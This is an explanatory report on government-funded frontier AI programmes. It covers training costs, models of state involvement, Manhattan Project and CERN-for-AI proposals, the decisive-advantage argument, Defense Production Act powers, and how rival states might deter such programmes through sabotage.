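# Government-funded frontier AI research programmes: the strategic case, the designs and the risk of concentrated power

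## What is a government-funded frontier AI programme?

In a government-funded frontier AI programme, a state pays some or all of the cost of developing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Private companies, most of them American, now build nearly all of these models. Some governments already fund this work, and others are under pressure to start. The options range from modest grants for university researchers to a single national project that would absorb a country's whole AI industry.

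### What a frontier model takes to build

Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defines frontier AI as models trained with the most compute so far that may also pose serious risks to national security. Compute is processing power, measured in arithmetic operations or numbers of chips. OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4, released in 2023, as it did to train GPT-2, released in 2019.

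A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, a computer feeds the model text, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. A training run repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on worked problems and examples of good answers. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough chips can run the model.

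A frontier AI programme needs chips, electricity, data and skilled staff. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Our World in Data puts GPT-2's training text at 4 billion tokens and GPT-4's at almost 13 trillion. In a 2024 study of development costs, Epoch AI found that hardware made up 47–67% of the total, research staff 29–49% and energy only 2–6%.

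The best-documented recent example of what a single training run costs is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million chip-hours, equivalent to 100,000 H100s working for a little over three months. Renting the chips at about $2 an hour would cost $490 million, and a second calculation, based on the purchase price of the hardware and the cost of power, gives the same figure. The run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what 31 average wind turbines produce in a year. Epoch had to infer the chip-hours from vague public statements by xAI, so that number and both cost estimates are uncertain.

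Half a billion dollars understates what a newcomer would have to spend, because a company tries out many ideas at smaller scale, generates training data and abandons failures before it commits to the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of models it released. Budgets have since grown. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A state that preferred to own its machines would face a large upfront cost, since a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip. Anthropic plans to spend more than ten times that amount in the coming years, according to the company's filing to sell shares, as reported in Forlini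 (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

Costs on this scale explain why the work left the universities. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the present wave of AI, on two consumer graphics cards. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates for the most expensive training run to date, which rose from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026, with a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4. Epoch's 2024 study projected runs of more than a billion dollars by 2027. The chart does not show one yet, though it covers only a subset of models. Belfield concludes that no academic group, open-source group or start-up can raise the money that the next generations of models will need, and that governing the frontier means dealing with five to ten of the world's biggest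 companies. The argument assumes, as Belfield says openly, that more compute will keep producing better models. If it stopped doing so, or if much cheaper methods turned up, the case for megaprojects of any kind would weaken.

Epoch points out that most of the money spent on developing frontier AI goes on finding out what works, so a competitor who learns from the leaders could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. A public budget that is far too small for a leading programme may therefore be more than enough for one that follows.

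### Degrees of state involvement

Governments can pay for AI development in many ways, which differ in how much the state spends and also in how much it decides. In rough order of rising involvement:

1. Research grants. The state pays scientists to work on a theme and leaves the methods to them. The 2024 call for NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, from the main US funder of university science, invited proposals on AI for astronomy and for the discovery of materials, among other themes.
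2. Subsidised compute. The state provides time on expensive machines free or below cost, as the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource has done for researchers since 2024.
3. Prizes. The state pays whoever gets a result. In 2005 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave $2 million to a Stanford team whose driverless car won a race across the desert.
4. Equity stakes. The state buys part of a company. The US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025.
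5. Public-private partnership. Government and companies share costs, work and some decisions. In Japan's Fifth Generation project, in the 1980s, the trade ministry paid and electronics firms lent their engineers.
6. State-run laboratory. The state employs the researchers and directs their work. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, trained the Falcon models, whose weights anyone may download.
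7. Single national project. One state-directed effort replaces or absorbs a country's competing developers. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, analyse a hypothetical "US National Project" of this type.
8. Joint project of allied states. Several governments fund and govern one effort. Belfield proposes a US-led partnership with allies and companies that would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well and later fold in the remaining projects.

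The order is approximate, because a government may own shares in a developer and never use its votes, or it may steer a company's research quite closely through a large contract with strict terms. Grants, prizes and shared machines mostly support the research around the frontier. A programme would have to add a great deal of money to any of them before it could train a model that matches the leading companies' best.

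### Funding, regulating and buying

States also shape frontier AI by regulating it, which costs them little and leaves companies to pay for development. Belfield distinguishes regulation from the allied partnership. Under the rules Belfield sketches, a company would notify the government before a frontier training run, describe its security measures, report its large data centres and share safety test results. The partnership would carry out the training run itself. Ho and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), make a similar separation at the international level, giving standard-setting to one organisation, access to cutting-edge AI to a second, which they call a Frontier AI Collaborative, and joint safety research to a third.

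Buying finished AI is different from funding its development. An agency that buys chatbot licences for its staff pays for a product that would exist without it. The distinction is less clear when a government signs a contract for a system that nobody has built yet, because the contract then finances the development. Much American weapons and space technology was developed under such contracts, and the best-known American proposal for a state AI programme relies on them too. A government can also be the funder, regulator and customer of a single company, in which case its officials may have to judge the safety of a model that their colleagues paid for and want to use.

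### From the Fifth Generation to the 2024 recommendation

Governments funded programmes to build thinking machines before the current technology existed. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason by logical inference over large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The ministry spent about ¥54 billion on it, roughly $400 million at the time. The engineers built working parallel computers and a programming language for them, but few people outside the project used either. General-purpose computers had meanwhile become cheap and fast, and in 1992 the ministry offered the project's software to the world for free.

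American officials had taken the Japanese plan as a challenge. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. The agency promised the armed services three demonstrations: a self-driving land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. In tests, the vehicle followed roads at low speed. The initiative came nowhere near its larger goal of general machine intelligence. DARPA cut back the AI work in the late 1980s and shifted its focus to high-performance computing, where the initiative had more lasting results.

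Both programmes backed reasoning from hand-written rules, an approach that later lost out to systems that learn from data. Their record is a fair warning about committing public money to one technical approach for ten years. The warning applies only partly today, because a government entering the field now can copy methods that companies have already shown to work. The harder part would be paying for those methods and keeping up as they change.

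The idea returned to American politics in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its *2024 Report to Congress*, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission, a bipartisan body of twelve that advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China, put this first among its 32 recommendations. It asked Congress to give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the top grade in the system that obliges American suppliers to fill priority orders ahead of others.

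All twelve members voted for the report as a whole, so the unanimous vote is weaker evidence of support for this one item than it may seem. The recommendation does not specify a budget or an agency to run the programme. Martina and Tong (2024), reporting for Reuters, noted that the Commission stressed public-private partnerships without giving a specific investment strategy. They also quoted the commissioner Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, who explained the reasoning by saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. The programme's goal is also unclear. The Commission described AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, but then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a different goal that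 many writers would call superintelligence.

### Two labels with several meanings

People use "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the secret wartime programme that built the American atomic bomb, to mean at least three different things. The Commission's version is the mildest. When Axios (2025) asked what the project would entail, the commissioner Michael Kuiken said that "it has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. That description doesn't require secrecy or a merger of the companies.

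In a second, more literal sense, a Manhattan Project for AI is a classified, centralised effort under military leadership. Chessen and Martell (2025) argue against this in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*. They prefer the model of the Apollo programme, a public, civilian-led effort that would also pay for energy supply, safety research, alternatives to today's technical approach and the spread of AI through the economy. They say both historical programmes cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year, or some $100 billion today. Their objection is partly to the name, since the Commission's text calls for neither secrecy nor military command, and Kuiken also cited Apollo.

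The third meaning is the most ambitious. It is close to Barnett and Scher's national project, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to take unilateral control of AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt, and they describe the scenario to advise against it. Their scenario draws on stories told by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

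"CERN for AI" is vaguer still, because people who want quite different institutions have used the comparison. CERN is the European particle-physics laboratory that its member states fund jointly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, first proposed a CERN for AI in 2017. The CLAIRE network's *CERN for AI* page traces its own version to 2018. That version would be publicly owned and operated infrastructure for European AI researchers, with some capacity to develop technology before it reaches the market.

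Others use the phrase to mean an international institute for safety research. Chatham House, the London think tank, lists Marcus and Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute, among the idea's supporters. Such an institute might study companies' frontier models without building any of its own. Chatham House points out that it would then depend on those companies for access and information.

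The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, criticises earlier proposals for focusing too narrowly on science and academia. It wants a European institute that can produce world-leading "trustworthy" models and win a share of the market for them, and it presents this as an answer to European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's call for a CERN for AI. The institute would compete with the American companies and have a budget comparable to theirs.

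Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, uses the same words in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* for a plan to combine the separate frontier efforts in one secure project. Brundage compares AI development today to a world in which each building is put up by one person, who lacks the time and expertise to do it well, because law or mistrust between countries keeps builders from working together. Brundage is "not totally sure" that this is the right overall plan.

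## Could public money and state powers give a country a decisive lead?

The boldest argument for a state programme is that it could win the AI race outright. The first country to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it overcome all rivals. Aschenbrenner (2024) gave the first full statement of this view in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that appeared five months before the Commission's recommendation. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than their supervisors, until the company dismissed him that spring. He now runs an investment fund that stands to profit if his forecasts come true. The argument runs through the whole essay and comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

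1. AI systems will soon do AI research themselves.
2. Progress then becomes so fast that a lead of a few months turns into a large gap in capability.
3. The leader can convert that gap into military and economic superiority.
4. Private companies can neither protect nor pay for the last stage of the work.
5. The state therefore has to take charge of it.

In a chapter called "The Project", Aschenbrenner expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The project might be a joint venture under defence contracts, much like the Pentagon's work with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He offers this mainly as a forecast, and says he would normally oppose heavy government involvement in industry. He models the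 timing on the Covid pandemic, when American officials dismissed the threat until March 2020 and Congress then appropriated more than 10% of annual GDP within weeks.

### How a small lead could grow

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts with the evidence up to May 2026 and found most of them on track. For example, Aschenbrenner predicted that models would learn to work on a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released such a model a few months after his essay. He also predicted that models would master a test of graduate-level science within one or two model generations. The best model scored 60% on that test when he wrote, and a Google model has since scored 94%.

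Automated research is further along than it was in 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that insiders at leading labs said AI was writing up to half of their company's code in February 2025, and that they expected it to write three quarters by the end of that year. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, though not all of it. Experiments also need chips, so even a company with a million automated researchers could run only as many experiments at once as its machines could handle. This limits how much automation can speed up research, though nobody knows where the limit is.

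The claim that leads will grow depends partly on measuring them in progress rather than time. Aschenbrenner imagines automated researchers making a decade of progress in a year. At that pace, a rival six months behind would trail by what would normally be five years of progress, but would still reach the leader's current position six months later. The lead is decisive only if the leader uses those months to do something the rival cannot undo, or if progress keeps accelerating for long enough that being six months late always means being far behind.

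A decisive lead must also be one that others can't copy. Aschenbrenner himself thinks that someone could explain the key methods in a one-hour call, and he expects China to steal them unless American companies greatly tighten their security. Theft may not be necessary, though, and Dubach cites R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as evidence that methods also spread through published papers and reverse engineering. In late 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the leading American models.

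Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead would help with safety. A country that was well ahead could pause for six months in the middle of the acceleration to check that it still controlled its systems, which it would be afraid to do in a tight race. This part of the argument requires a comfortable lead rather than a decisive one, and it works only if the leading country spends the time on safety.

### From better AI to superiority

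The essay's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army. An American-led coalition of about the same size, with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military invention into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's. He thinks this would hold even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and cheap interceptors could stop its missiles. He also thinks robot factories might push economic growth to tens of percent a year.

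The coalition won with weapons that its members had spent those decades building and learning to use. Even a brilliant drone design needs a factory, and Aschenbrenner concedes that many frictions could slow things down. His fallback is hacking, which needs no factory and might shut down an enemy's forces directly. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nothing that has happened so far tests this premise, which has the least evidence behind it. Chessen and Martell reject it as "dangerous and misguided" to treat AGI as a "wonder weapon" that brings a decisive advantage simply by existing, and expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology that is valuable in countless fields. Rivals who believed in the wonder weapon might race harder or try to sabotage the programme.

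### Security that companies will not buy

Harris and Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Insiders told them that foreign states regularly stole model weights, and one researcher described a running joke that the lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying.

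A former OpenAI researcher suggests that the company's leaders understand the danger of weak security but tolerate it because nobody will fire them for it, whereas tighter security could make them lose the race. The researcher acknowledges that this is a guess about their motives. But the company also has a familiar economic reason to underinvest in security, because it pays for the protection while much of the loss from a theft would fall on the rest of the country.

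It's hard to know how much weight to put on these findings, because the sources are mostly anonymous and the published text has long redactions, so outsiders cannot check the central claim. Public cases support a weaker claim. For instance, a former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese firms, and Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a key that opened encrypted data on Microsoft's servers.

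A government project would inherit some of the same problems. American data centres rely on components made in China and on chips made mostly in Taiwan, and Harris and Harris warn that a national project built from today's parts could contain Chinese surveillance devices. Moving that production to the United States would take years. Harris and Harris recommend building a new data centre with security designed in from the start. This is expensive and slow, and they want work to begin before anyone knows whether superintelligence is close.

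### What a Manhattan-sized budget would buy

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI how large a training run an American national project could manage. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool the private sector's chips and spend as heavily as it had on the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of economic output (GDP) at its peak, which would be about $122 billion today. NASA's budget at the peak of the Apollo programme was 0.8%, or about $244 billion. Aschenbrenner, like Chessen and Martell, puts Apollo at half that share, so writers who ask for "another Apollo" may have different sums in mind.

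Berg and Ho take the higher figure and spend it every year for three years. They assume that 80% goes on hardware and that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year. An H100 chip performs about 22 billion operations per second for each dollar of its price. The project then runs all its chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of their maximum speed, and gains a factor of two by using less precise arithmetic:

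0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

As a check, they project Nvidia's sales to American customers and assume that the project gets most of the chips. This would give it the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, lies between the two estimates. It is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and 500 times that of the largest run known at the time.

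An earlier Epoch study asked whether, without a national project, compute could keep growing fourfold each year until runs reached about this size at the end of the decade. Compared with that timeline, the project would bring the scaling of compute forward by about two years. Much of that gain would come from pooling existing chips under one organisation, which would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five before the government bought anything. At the usual rate of growth, that increase would take about a year.

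The estimate looks weakest on electricity. Berg and Ho find that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, about 30% more than New York City uses on average. Gas-fired plants already planned for 2027 could supply that much, so they expect chips to run short before power does. They reasonably assume that chips become 40% more efficient each year, but they also seem to reduce the power in line with the 40% utilisation rate. A chip doing 40% of its maximum arithmetic still draws most of its maximum power. Without that reduction, the project would need about 18 gigawatts. A cruder check based on a price of $38 billion per gigawatt of finished data centre gives a similar answer, since three years of Apollo-sized budgets would pay for 19 gigawatts. Aschenbrenner may therefore have been closer to the truth in expecting power to be the tightest limit.

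Berg and Ho have their own reservations. A war over Taiwan might prompt such a project, but it would also cut off the project's chip supply. The smaller trial runs that precede a very large one take time whatever the budget. Buying so many chips at once would raise their price. Even if everything went well, two years of compute scaling would be worth less than two years of AI progress, because progress also depends on better methods. Aschenbrenner credits better methods with at least half of all progress.

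### Public money beside private money

Since that estimate appeared, private spending has grown so much that the famous programmes look small by comparison. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending that four American technology companies plan for 2026. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the total is nearly three times the 2024 level.

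| Spender | One year's spending |
| --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project, same share of GDP today | $122 billion |
| Apollo, same share of GDP today | $244 billion |
| Amazon, 2026 | $220 billion |
| Google, 2026 | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft, 2026 | $170 billion |
| Meta, 2026 | $135–145 billion |
| The four companies together, 2026 | $720–740 billion |

An Apollo-sized programme would spend a third of what these four companies spend, and a Manhattan-sized one a sixth. The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Their plans for the year come to roughly 2.4% of GDP, three times Apollo's peak. These figures somewhat overstate their investment in frontier AI, since capital spending also covers warehouses, ordinary cloud services and data centres abroad, and many of the AI chips serve customers rather than train frontier models. Even so, it is very hard to argue that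 private firms cannot finance the work. Aschenbrenner himself forecast in his essay that total AI investment would reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, most of it commercial.

Spread across the industry, another $244 billion a year would raise the four companies' total by a third. With compute growing fourfold each year, a one-off increase of a third equals about two and a half months of growth. If the money all went to a single new developer, that developer would have a slightly larger budget than Amazon's. It might join the leaders after some years of building, but a decisive lead seems unlikely. Berg and Ho's date would also now be later, because it depended on three years of spending starting in 2025, and no such project began that year.

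A government could still pay for things that companies fund poorly. Harris and Harris argue that companies have little commercial reason to study how to control a superintelligence, since most current control work protects their brands, and that the government will have to pay for much of that research. The same goes for security beyond what a company needs for its own business. A government could also pay companies to lend their chips for one enormous training run. This would be the cheapest route to Berg and Ho's extra year, although the companies would rather use the chips to serve customers and would want compensation for the lost sales.

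Private investment could also stop. Chang reports that investors are watching closely for the spending to produce returns. If they lost patience, a government could keep building while the companies cut back. That is a reason to have a programme ready even if the companies can afford the job today.

### Permits, power and priority orders

A state also has powers that no company can buy. It can change the rules for building, have suppliers fill its orders first and use its intelligence services.

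Aschenbrenner thinks America's obstacles to building data centres are entirely self-made. He would exempt the centres from federal environmental review, override the regulators of local utilities and open up federal land. He also thinks there is enough fuel. A 100-gigawatt cluster, far larger than anything in Berg and Ho's estimate, would need about $100 billion of power plants and about 1,200 new gas wells in the region around Pennsylvania, which 40 drilling rigs could complete in under a year. He admits that the turbines would be harder to get. Dubach reports that waiting times for large turbines, which permits do not shorten, have since reached six years, and that manufacturers' order books are full through 2027.

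The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the US president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes its main powers. The government regularly uses the power to give orders priority ratings, for software as well as hardware, and the Commission wanted such ratings for AI suppliers. The government can also make a company accept a contract, or allocate materials, services and facilities as the president thinks necessary. Officials used these broader powers during the Korean War to ration copper and aluminium. They have hardly used the allocation power since, apart from medical supplies in the pandemic, and the courts have rarely had to rule on the law's limits.

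The state power with the firmest legal basis for helping a national AI project is the power to put its orders for chips, turbines and electrical transformers ahead of other buyers' orders. This does not increase the supply, so another buyer has to wait, and that buyer may well be a utility or a rival American AI company. A country gains only if one well-supplied project is worth more to it than several that are each short of something.

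Washington has been widening its use of the Defense Production Act in energy. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the Interior and Energy departments each use the act's energy powers independently, though it announced no specific project (*Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments*, Fingerlakes1.com, 2026). A month later the Energy Department turned to funds under the act to get more out of the power grid (Boudreau, 2026, *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*). Federal energy powers can also work against data centres. In October 2026 a federal emergency order allowed an electricity distributor to move its largest customers onto back-up power to prevent blackouts, which could affect data centres (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).

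A dispute in February 2026 offers the best evidence of how far the government might go with a developer. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a few days to agree to the Pentagon's terms and threatened to invoke the act if it refused. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have had a respectable case for demanding the existing model without the restrictions in its contract. An order to retrain the model would have been much harder to defend, because it looks like a demand for a new product, and the regulations normally let a company refuse orders for things it does not supply. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said that either step would be "without precedent". The courts never had to decide,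 because when Anthropic refused, the government labelled it a supply-chain risk instead, as the law firm Jones Walker recounts.

Merging several competing companies would go much further than retraining one model. The power to allocate "facilities" might cover their data centres, but the researchers could still resign. A single project on Aschenbrenner's scale would probably need either the companies' consent or a new law from Congress. The government may not have to issue an order, since, as Rozenshtein points out, a credible threat can be enough to change a company's behaviour.

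The security services can make the most distinctive contribution. They can vet staff, guard buildings, watch for foreign agents and warn a lab about operations that it could not detect alone. Harris and Harris say that China's spies may now know more about an American lab's latest advances than the US government does, because American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies. Closer protection would take away some of the researchers' freedom. Aschenbrenner expects constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms and limits on leaving the job, and some of the best researchers might refuse to work that way.

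American policy has not followed the path Aschenbrenner predicted. Dubach found in May 2026 that the companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions in spending, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for a national project. The government had instead loosened export controls and allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China in return for a 25% cut. Defence contracts with AI companies had grown, so part of the forecast came true in a milder form. The forecast is hard to refute before 2028, because its dates run until then and Aschenbrenner's point about Covid was that governments move late and then all at once.

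### The comparison with electricity

Most of the technologies that armies depend on did not come from a government programme like the Manhattan Project. Private firms developed most of electricity, and governments bought it like everyone else, even though it gave enormous advantages to the countries that adopted it first and no modern weapon can be made without it. The same is true of steel and, for the most part, of computing. Armed forces keep the last few steps of making a weapon secret. For example, anyone may study jet engines, but building a stealth bomber takes the blueprints and the engineers who understand them.

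A frontier model may be a general input that becomes a weapon only when someone combines it with secret data, special tools and military hardware. If so, a defence ministry could guard these additions and leave the rest of the industry alone. No single project could keep the technology to itself for long, and there would be little reason to try. Aschenbrenner's essay gives this view some support, since it describes current models as "hobbled" until developers add tools and context.

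Dubach explains that atomic bombs were unusual because they need uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which states could control. The secrets alone were never enough to build one. But anyone who steals an AI model's weights can copy them without limit, so Dubach concludes that AI lacks the physical basis on which nuclear controls relied.

Training a frontier model, however, takes a vast number of advanced chips, which very few manufacturers make, and a large data centre is about as hard to hide as a uranium enrichment plant. A government that controlled the chips could at least decide who trains new frontier models, though it could not recall existing ones.

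The comparison with electricity also fails if AI takes over AI research, because the first country to reach that point can use its models to build stronger ones, while electricity never designed better power stations. This is also the case in which Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest. For today's models, the comparison seems to me the better guide. How well it holds in two years will depend mostly on how far automated research gets.

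### An Apollo programme instead

Chessen and Martell treat AI as a general-purpose technology and ask what a government should fund if nobody can monopolise it. They follow the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a country's power depends mainly on how widely its economy and society use a technology. They propose, among other things, a network of local offices to help small businesses adopt AI, like those that bring new farming methods to American farmers. They also suggest a national collection of data on how human experts solve complex problems. They would fund alternatives to today's AI methods because China might find one that works better.

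They doubt that the United States would outbuild China. China plans to build 150 nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and by their account its annual expansion of power generation is five times America's. They also worry about public trust. By their count, nuclear power has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet it lost public support because people associated it with bombs and invisible radiation. A secret military AI project could turn the public against AI in the same way, and could also put a great deal of power in few hands.

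The name "Apollo" fits the proposal only loosely, because the original was a race against the Soviet Union with one target and a deadline, while Chessen and Martell list seven objectives and no end point. Their programme would be of little help if Aschenbrenner is right, because a country cannot set up local advice offices in the few months when he thinks everything will be decided. If he is wrong, their programme is the better use of public money, since companies are already spending three times the share of GDP that Apollo took on the profitable part of the work.

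## How would rival states respond to such a programme?

A programme that aims for a decisive lead gives other countries a reason to stop it. If they believe that whoever builds superintelligence first could disarm everyone else, they may think it too risky to wait and see how the winner behaves. They might spy on the project, sabotage it, start their own or even go to war. This objection rests on the same forecasts as the programme itself, and it grows stronger as more governments come to believe them. American officials have been open about their ambitions. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

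### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known account of how rivals would react is *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect states to answer any bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to strike first because the other could still destroy it. Under MAIM, by contrast, the threatened attack comes before the dangerous project is finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

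A rival would escalate in steps, each of which gives the other side a chance to back down:

1. Espionage, to find out how far the project has got.
2. Covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on the project.
4. Physical attacks on its data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, including attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research as an example of what should trigger sabotage. He expects this stage to last for months and to be visible to spies. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are currently easy to attack because data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most labs have poor security and the supply of chips is fragile.

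To keep the standoff stable, governments following the strategy would discuss their thresholds, allow inspections and build data centres far from cities. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see a drastic escalation. This conflicts with the case for a national project, whose advocates want a site that no foreign state can penetrate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left to deter them.

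### Would the threat deter anyone?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, tests the idea against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds it weak on several. Deterrence needs a line that both sides can recognise, but automated research grows gradually out of ordinary AI-assisted programming, so a country could creep towards automated research without clearly crossing a line. The plan for inspections also looks circular, because a state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but would need them to know when to carry out the threat.

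Sabotage may only cause delay. Engineers who discover that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI also describes war games in which the American and Chinese players sabotaged each other's projects and both carried on, somewhat more slowly. These games were few and informal, but the result is what one would expect if neither side can stop the other's project through sabotage.

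Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state loses about as much by giving in to the threat as it would in the attack, since either way it loses its programme. It may as well keep going and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by doing so. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the American power grid. That evidence is weak, because nobody knows how many attacks the warning prevented.

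A different problem is that states may misjudge a rival's progress, as Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better methods, which are much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials for this reason. If China stockpiled chips for a cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack. It might also miss a real breakthrough. Closer spying would reduce both errors, but agents who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too.

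Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many of these criticisms apply to any race for superintelligence, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They are right, so the criticisms are relevant to any state programme that aims for dominance. MIRI agrees that states will respond, but Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, as Hendrycks and Khoja report, doubt that governments have enough foresight to act in time. MIRI also wonders why, apart from export controls, there was no sign of such threats or sabotage in 2025. Perhaps governments did not yet believe in superintelligence, or thought it was too far away to justify the risk.

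### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Gibbons accepts part of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies also make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. But a missile does its damage when it is launched, while a released model does harm later, when someone misuses it. Gibbons wants the US government to have more time to prepare for such threats. Releasing a model also puts it in foreign hands, so a rival sees a race unlike the secret work at Los Alamos.

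The nuclear comparison matters most for the question of whether superintelligence could cancel out a rival's nuclear weapons. Two essays in a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), address this. In one, James Fearon argues that AI will not make a safe first strike possible, since nobody could test such an attack in advance and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from networks. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also thinks that nuclear powers could probably protect their arsenals well enough. In the other RAND essay, Karl Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe. If China wrongly feared that an American project was about to make its missiles useless, it might still attack, so a programme could raise the risk of war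 even if it could never deliver that superiority.

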